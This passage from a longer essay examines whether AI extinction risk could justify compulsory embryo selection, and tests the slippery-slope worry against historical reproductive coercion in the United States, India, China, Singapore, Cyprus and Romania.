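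Counting lost freedom as an existential harm doesn't show how large the harm is. Permanent totalitarian rule might be as bad as extinction, as the argument about dictatorship assumed. A mild penalty in a country that stays democratic would be nowhere near as bad. A supporter of the mandate could admit that it does some existential harm and still think the lives it saves matter more.

Crutchfield also objects that the people who volunteer for moral enhancement are not the ones we should worry about. He is surely right that someone who wants to start a plague wouldn't volunteer. But the objection has little force against voluntary embryo selection, because it is the volunteers' children who are supposed to help. Rakić's preference for voluntary enhancement is therefore easier to defend for embryo selection than for the treatments he was writing about.

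### When someone accepts the conclusion

The reductio relies on people finding its conclusion unacceptable. Someone who thinks a government may force couples to use embryo selection to prevent extinction rejects premise 5, and the argument gives him no reason to change his mind. A critic could offer a harsher example that he might reject, such as compelled births. If he accepts every example, the critic has to argue directly that coercion is wrong or that it would fail.

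None of the authors above proposes compulsory embryo selection against AI extinction risk, but their work shows that serious writers do argue from catastrophe to compulsion. Savulescu is the clearest case. In 2001, writing about the welfare of the child, he thought that we may persuade parents to select the best embryo but not force them. In 2008, writing about the survival of humanity, he and Persson concluded that moral enhancement should be obligatory. He didn't contradict himself, because he was discussing a different technology, but critics of the extinction argument fear that higher stakes will make coercion seem justified in just this way.

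An author can consistently accept compulsion in one case and reject it in another. Crutchfield gives the most explicit conditions for accepting it, and compulsory embryo selection meets few of them.

| Condition | Moral enhancement, as Crutchfield imagines it | Compulsory embryo selection against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nothing else would prevent ultimate harm | A pause, safety research or paid volunteers might |
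| Safety | Doctors can give it without serious harm | Unwilling women face egg collection |
| Effectiveness | A 10 per cent chance of success may be enough | About 1 in 22 million for each year of births |
| Who must take part | Nearly everyone who could cause a disaster | Perhaps only a few willing couples |

Crutchfield also says that a 50 per cent chance of ultimate harm seems enough to justify starting a programme, but one in a thousand does not. This is much more cautious than premise 1, which sets no minimum probability. It also fits badly with his claim that ultimate harm is indefinitely bad, since a thousandth of an indefinitely large harm is still indefinitely large. If he keeps the cut-off, he can reject programmes against less likely harms. The mandate fails for a different reason, which is that embryo selection is neither necessary nor likely to work, because Hinton's estimates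 of the danger from AI are far above the cut-off. Even the imagined method that added 50 IQ points would need about 27 years of compulsion to have a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction, and Crutchfield suggests that no programme with so low a chance of success should go ahead.

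## What governments did when reproduction was treated as a threat

Several governments have used force to control who has children and how many, and their officials often said this was necessary to prevent a disaster. No government has forced anyone to take Crutchfield's treatments or to select an embryo, so these cases are the best evidence for testing the slippery slope argument.

### Holmes's argument from vaccination to sterilisation

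In 1924 Virginia let the heads of certain state institutions sterilise inmates whom they judged to have hereditary insanity or "imbecility". The legislature argued that this would help the inmates too, because many of them would be a menace if released but could safely support themselves once sterilised. The first woman chosen was Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her mother lived in the same institution, and the state said that both women and Buck's baby daughter were feeble-minded. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise her, with one justice dissenting.

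Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, which appears in full in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927). He argued that if the public welfare may require the best citizens to give their lives, as in war, it should also be able to require "lesser sacrifices" from people who he said already weakened the state, to keep the country from being "swamped with incompetence". He then cited *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 case about smallpox, and wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

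Holmes reasoned in the way the reductio is meant to warn against. He took two kinds of coercion that most of his readers accepted, drew from them the principle that the public good can outweigh a person's control over her own body, and used it to justify something much worse. If only the sizes of the sacrifice and the public benefit count, his conclusion is hard to avoid.

The vaccination case supported much less than Holmes claimed. Massachusetts fined Henning Jacobson five dollars for refusing vaccination during an outbreak, but did not vaccinate him by force. An unvaccinated man may also infect his neighbours within days, whereas any harm from Buck's future children lay decades away, and her sterilization was permanent. Holmes still used the case, in one sentence, to justify surgery. A fine for refusing embryo selection would carry a similar risk, even if its proponents meant to stop there,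 because a later judge can cite it as a precedent.

Holmes's comparison with war is harder to answer. *Buck v. Bell: Due Process of Law?*, a journal article criticising the decision, says that once we let the state demand the supreme sacrifice, "tyrants and logicians alike" can easily conclude that it may demand every lesser one. The article replies that free governments recognise evils greater than death. If so, a state that may send people to war might still have no right to sterilise them. This is a good reply to Holmes, but it doesn't work against mild coercion such as a compulsory blood test, which is a smaller sacrifice than death in battle.

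Holmes also had the facts wrong. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck was not feeble-minded, that she had become pregnant after a rape, and that her own lawyer was working with the other side. Her daughter did well at school before she died at eight. The Virginia law gave inmates notice, a guardian, a hearing and two appeals. Holmes praised these safeguards, but they failed to protect Buck because the officials and judges who ran the procedure believed that people like her were a danger.

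Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, more than ten years before state fairs began giving medals to "fitter families", so the American record doesn't show a slide from encouragement to force. But *Buck v. Bell* helped coercion spread. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the case, 31 states eventually had sterilisation programmes, many using the wording of Virginia's law. Doctors sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. Hitler cited the American laws as a precedent, and Nazi Germany went on to sterilise about 400,000 people.

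No court ruling ended the American programmes. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising certain criminals but did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. Karst (1986) describes *Buck* as a precedent of doubtful authority that is still cited. Most states gave up sterilisation during the 1960s, but North Carolina continued until 1977.

### Hardin's case against the freedom to breed

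By 1968, when the ecologist Garrett Hardin published his article *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the fear had changed from too many of the wrong children to too many children altogether. Hardin imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state had the same incentive, because other people help pay for their children. He concluded that freedom to breed was intolerable, and he wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

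He also argued that a voluntary programme based on appeals to conscience would backfire in the long run. People who listened would have fewer children than those who didn't, and if parents passed on their conscientiousness, each generation would contain fewer people willing to listen.

That argument depends on one family's restraint being wasted if other families keep having many children. It doesn't apply to embryo selection, because a selected child can work on AI whatever other families do.

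Hardin's point about incentives does apply to embryo selection. If an exceptionally able child helps to prevent extinction, everyone benefits but the parents pay for the IVF, so fewer parents will choose selection than would be best for everyone. Economists usually answer such problems with a subsidy, which would encourage parents to choose selection without punishing anyone who refuses. Hardin's "coercion" also includes some fairly mild measures, such as taxes, which he compared to parking meters. But he required only a majority to agree, and a majority can agree to do terrible things to a minority, as majorities did in most of the states that copied Virginia.

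### India's sterilisation campaign

India started a voluntary family planning programme in 1952 and later paid people to be sterilised. In June 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a national emergency, jailed her opponents and suspended many civil liberties. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that the government first offered larger incentives, including radios, but too few people accepted them for it to meet its targets.

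In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, explained why the government would go further. In a speech published as *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh*, he called poverty the real enemy and accepted that education and economic growth would bring birth rates down. But he thought waiting for them was impractical, because time was short and population growth was itself slowing the economy, so he said the country needed a "direct assault" on the problem.

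People who expect AGI soon can argue for compulsion in the same way, by granting that gentler methods work but saying they will work too late. Karan Singh held back from proposing a national law on compulsory sterilisation only because many areas lacked the clinics and administrators for it. He told the states that they could pass such laws themselves and advised a limit of three children. IVF is much more complicated than a vasectomy, so practical difficulty gives some protection against compulsory embryo selection for now, but cheaper and simpler methods would remove that protection.

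India's central government gave each state a sterilisation quota. States withheld pay and promotions from employees, including teachers, until they were sterilised or recruited enough other people for sterilisation. Families had to show a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation or a ration card. In some places the police used violence. Doctors performed 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77, nearly twice the national target of 4.3 million reported in the Lancaster University magazine The Luminary. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million the year before. A government inquiry recorded 1,778 complaints of deaths (cited in Sur, 2021, *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*).

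Voters ended the campaign by defeating Gandhi in the election she called for March 1977. Several scholars think sterilisation was the biggest issue. Sterilisations fell below one million in the following year, well under the level before the campaign, because the coercion had put people off an operation that many used to accept.

Singh and Vincent find no evidence that the campaign even achieved its aim of reducing fertility. Comparing districts before and after the campaign, they find that murders rose by 17 per cent in the more coercive districts relative to the less coercive ones, and that the difference lasted for decades. Reported rapes rose by 33 per cent, though some of that increase may reflect women's greater willingness to report them. Murder figures are more reliable because few murders go unnoticed.

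Sur finds that people in the states with the most forced sterilisation are less likely to use public clinics today, even where a qualified doctor would treat them for free. An average increase in sterilisations lowers the use of public health care by about 19 percentage points, compared with average use of 44 per cent. This estimate is less secure because it relies on states close to Delhi having sterilised more people, and those states may differ from distant ones in other ways. Sur checked several possible differences, including population growth, income and voting, and found none that would explain the result.

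These results support the earlier worry that a backlash against a mandate could outweigh the mandate's benefits. If women came to associate fertility clinics with the police, some couples who would otherwise have chosen selection might avoid them.

### Song Jian's projections and China's one-child policy

China's case suggests that force does not always fail. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* shows that compulsion began about ten years before the policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, the government had promoted birth control without requiring it. In 1971 the State Council set targets for population growth, and officials began to enforce later marriage, longer gaps between births and a limit of two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local workers recorded women's menstrual cycles to detect unauthorised pregnancies, and threatened to deny extra babies the registration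 they needed for rations and schooling.

China's fertility fell from nearly six births per woman around 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) attributes most of that fall to coercion. Even so, the leadership wanted a stricter limit on births, because it hoped slower population growth would make the country richer faster.

Song Jian, a missile scientist, supplied the calculations for China's one-child policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the policy's central ideas to Western science. Song's group drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used computer models to warn of global collapse. The group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less, and that reaching it would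 require a fertility rate close to one child per woman.

A simplified calculation shows why such projections can look so alarming:

$$B_t \approx B_0 \left(\frac{f}{2.1}\right)^{t/28}$$

Here $B_0$ is the current number of births a year, $B_t$ is the number a year after $t$ years, and $f$ is the number of children per woman. A generation lasts about 28 years and replaces itself when $f$ is roughly 2.1. After a century, there would be about 3.6 times as many births a year at three children per woman, and about 7 per cent as many at one. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that fertility will stay constant for a hundred years, and China's fertility had halved in the previous ten.

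Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, that Song treated people like missiles. His formulas came from rocket science, and China had no reliable population data to put into them. Many rural families could not imagine having only one child. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, argued this in important meetings and lost. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh writes that Song persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only way out.

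China's one-child limit wasn't necessary. *Challenging Myths* cites research showing that a limit of two well-spaced children could have brought fertility down to about replacement level. In one passage, Benson-Tilsen would allow coercion only when it is "absolutely necessary", but Song, a confident scientist with a computer, easily convinced a government that it was. The Club of Rome's report did not call for forced abortions either, but its writers had no control over how Song would use it.

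In 1983 alone, doctors in China performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. The next year, the government began to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Despite this force, fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s before it fell again. *Challenging Myths* attributes most of the later decline to economic growth and points out that China's East Asian neighbours reached similarly low fertility with voluntary programmes.

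China ended its one-child policy when the government began to worry about having too few young people. The encyclopedia entry *One-child policy* says China replaced the limit with a two-child limit in 2015 and abolished all limits and penalties in 2021. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022) reports that the authorities have nevertheless subjected Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang to forced abortions and sterilisations.

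### Singapore's policy on inherited intelligence

Singapore is the closest case to a state policy of breeding for intelligence. In 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, noticed that women with degrees were marrying late and having few babies. He called this dangerous for the country's talent pool, according to Singapore Women's Hall of Fame's *Our Perplexing Population Problem*. The government reasoned that a degree was evidence of a superior mind, which a mother would pass on to her children, according to openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore*. In 1984 the state set up the Social Development Unit because it was concerned that graduates were marrying too late.

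Singapore: The Improbable Nation, an online history, describes the main incentives. Graduates' children got priority for school places. Mothers with little education could receive $10,000 if they were sterilised after their first or second child. The history is anonymous, so it needs some caution, but its general outline agrees with the other accounts.

A woman who refused the $10,000 lost nothing she already had, so the payment counts as encouragement. But a poor woman might have found the money very hard to refuse, and she would remain sterilised even if her circumstances improved. The policy was also insulting, because the government told some mothers that the country needed more children like theirs and paid others to stop having them. Benson-Tilsen's objection to paying "certain types of people" to have or not have children applies exactly to this policy.

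Paying for sterilisation, like any policy that only prevents births, could not add exceptional people. The school places might have added a few if they had led any graduates to have another child.

Singapore's earlier population policy does fit the slippery slope. It began in the 1960s with advice and contraceptives, and by the 1970s it penalised large families through higher hospital fees and lower priority for schools. But the 1983 scheme went no further towards force. *The Improbable Nation* reports that it angered people across racial and class lines, including some members of the ruling party. The party's vote share fell by about 13 percentage points in the 1984 election, though an unpopular plan to delay access to retirement savings also contributed. The government dropped the scheme's school priority in 1985, and by 1987 it was urging everyone who could afford it to have three or more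 children.

### Screening programmes that left the decision to couples

Other communities responded to inherited disease without controlling who had children. Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children by about age five, affects only those who inherit a faulty gene from both parents. Among Ashkenazi Jews, about one person in 27 carries the gene. Both partners are therefore carriers in about one couple in 730, and each of their children has a one in four chance of having the disease.

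Joseph Ekstein, a New York rabbi who had lost four children to Tay-Sachs, founded the screening organisation Dor Yeshorim in 1983. It tests young Orthodox Jews, often at school, and gives each of them a number. Before a match becomes serious, the families can submit both numbers to learn whether the two people carry the same disease. Unless they do, neither learns their own result, so most carriers avoid a stigma that could ruin their chances of marriage.

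No law requires the test, and two carriers may still marry. But in a community where matchmakers expect the test, a young man who refuses it may have trouble finding a wife. Dor Yeshorim has also faced criticism for withholding results from the people it tests. Its success depends partly on the kind of social pressure that Benson-Tilsen wants professional norms to limit.

Cyprus went further. About one Cypriot in seven carries beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose severe form requires lifelong transfusions. Without screening, both partners would be carriers in about one couple in 49, and about one baby in 200 would have the disease. In the 1970s doctors calculated that as treatment kept more patients alive, the island would eventually be unable to supply enough blood or pay for the drugs. The health service faced a real prospect of disaster, and the forecast rested on much better data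 than Song's.

From 1983 the Orthodox Church required couples to show a certificate that they had taken the test and received advice before it would marry them. The certificate did not reveal the result, and the Church married couples whatever the result was. Very few couples separated. Most carrier couples married and used prenatal testing and abortion, and within a few years almost no babies were born with the disease.

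At the time, most Greek Cypriots could marry only through the church, which required a carrier test, so couples who refused it generally could not marry. This made the test compulsory in practice, although the state did not impose it. But couples were compelled only to learn whether they were carriers, and in forty years the requirement has not led to compulsory abortion or a ban on marriages between carriers.

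Israel relies on publicly funded treatment and leaves couples free to refuse IVF and testing, although the idea that reproduction should serve the nation was present there too. Mother Jones quotes the geneticist Raphael Falk, who wrote that Zionists "conceived of eugenics as part of their mission to restore the Jewish people". Some feminist scholars argue that free treatment adds to the pressure in a society that strongly expects women to have children. A woman who wants to stop after several failed cycles can no longer say that she can't afford another.

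These programmes could rely on choice because couples shared their aim. Hardly any parents want a child with Tay-Sachs, so most act on the information once they have it. Parents who care about their own child have much less reason to select for researchers who might prevent an AI catastrophe. If a government subsidised selection for that purpose and parents chose other traits, it would be disappointed, as the Indian government was when too few people accepted the radios. Proponents therefore have a good practical reason to base their public case on parents' own aims.

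### How much the cases support the slippery slope

The cases differ in where they started and in what stopped them.

| Case | Did encouragement come first? | Strongest measure | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Forced sterilisation | States slowly abandoned it |
| India | Yes | Forced sterilisation | Voters |
| China | Yes | Forced abortion and sterilisation | Leaders came to want more births |
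| Singapore | Yes | Penalties for large families | Voters, and falling birth rates |
| Dor Yeshorim | Yes | Social pressure to take a test | Couples keep the decision |
| Cyprus | Yes | A test before marriage | Couples keep the decision |
| Israel | Yes | Public funding | Couples keep the decision |

Encouragement came before coercion in India, China and Singapore, but that doesn't mean encouragement usually leads to coercion. Suppose 60 governments encouraged smaller families and five of them later used force. Historians would write about those five rather than the 55 that never used force. To find the real rate, we would need a list of every government that ever encouraged or discouraged births. The cases here don't come from such a list. India and China, for example, are included because they became notorious.

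*Challenging Myths* identifies sixteen countries with at least a million people that had birth rates close to China's in 1970 but no compulsory programme. They included Brazil, Colombia, South Korea and Thailand. By 1998 their average birth rate had fallen from about 36 per thousand people to 22. The comparison leaves out countries that used compulsion, so it can't show how often governments that feared overpopulation resorted to force, but it does show that several of them did not.

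The coercion also had mixed causes. American states wanted to save money on institutions, and many officials despised the people they sterilised. In India, the same argument about population applied to the whole country, but the states nearest Delhi used much more force. Sur cites an earlier estimate that distance from the capital explains two-thirds of the difference between states. Historians attribute this pattern to the prime minister's son, Sanjay Gandhi, who pressed officials in the north to meet their targets. He used the fear of overpopulation as a justification, but it would not have led to so much damage without his power and the suspension of civil liberties.

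Holmes, Karan Singh and Song all argued that coercion was needed to prevent a disaster, and all exaggerated the danger or the need for force. Their mistakes show that officials who believe a disaster is coming are poor judges of whether force is necessary. They don't show that the danger from AI is exaggerated, which depends on evidence about AI. Governments can also change their minds about which disaster to fear. Within a few decades, both China and Singapore went from discouraging births to encouraging them, and by then many people could no longer have the children their governments wanted.

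Nearly all of this coercion aimed to prevent births, whereas a mandate for embryo selection would try to change which children are born. Romania is the main example of a state that forced women to have children. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu, its communist ruler, banned most abortions and made contraceptives very hard to get, because he feared the population was growing too slowly. Births nearly doubled the next year, then fell as women found illegal ways to end their pregnancies. About 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the revolution of 1989 ended the policy.

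Elections stopped coercion fastest when it threatened the majority. Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi within a year of the start of her government's mass sterilisation campaign, while American state governments sterilised people in institutions for about 60 years and lost few votes over it. A mandate that sent every couple to a fertility clinic would probably meet resistance like India's. If a government required only a small group, such as prisoners or women on welfare, to select embryos or bear selected children, voters would be less likely to protect them.

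Targets are another warning sign. India gave its states quotas, and by the 1990s a Chinese official who missed his birth target could lose a promotion however well he had done at everything else. Under such a system, each couple who refuses can hurt an official's career. An optional subsidy doesn't create that pressure. But if a government announced that 60 per cent of couples must use embryo selection by a certain year, and judged its officials by the result, the policy would still be officially voluntary, but those officials would have the same reason to use force as India's had in 1976.
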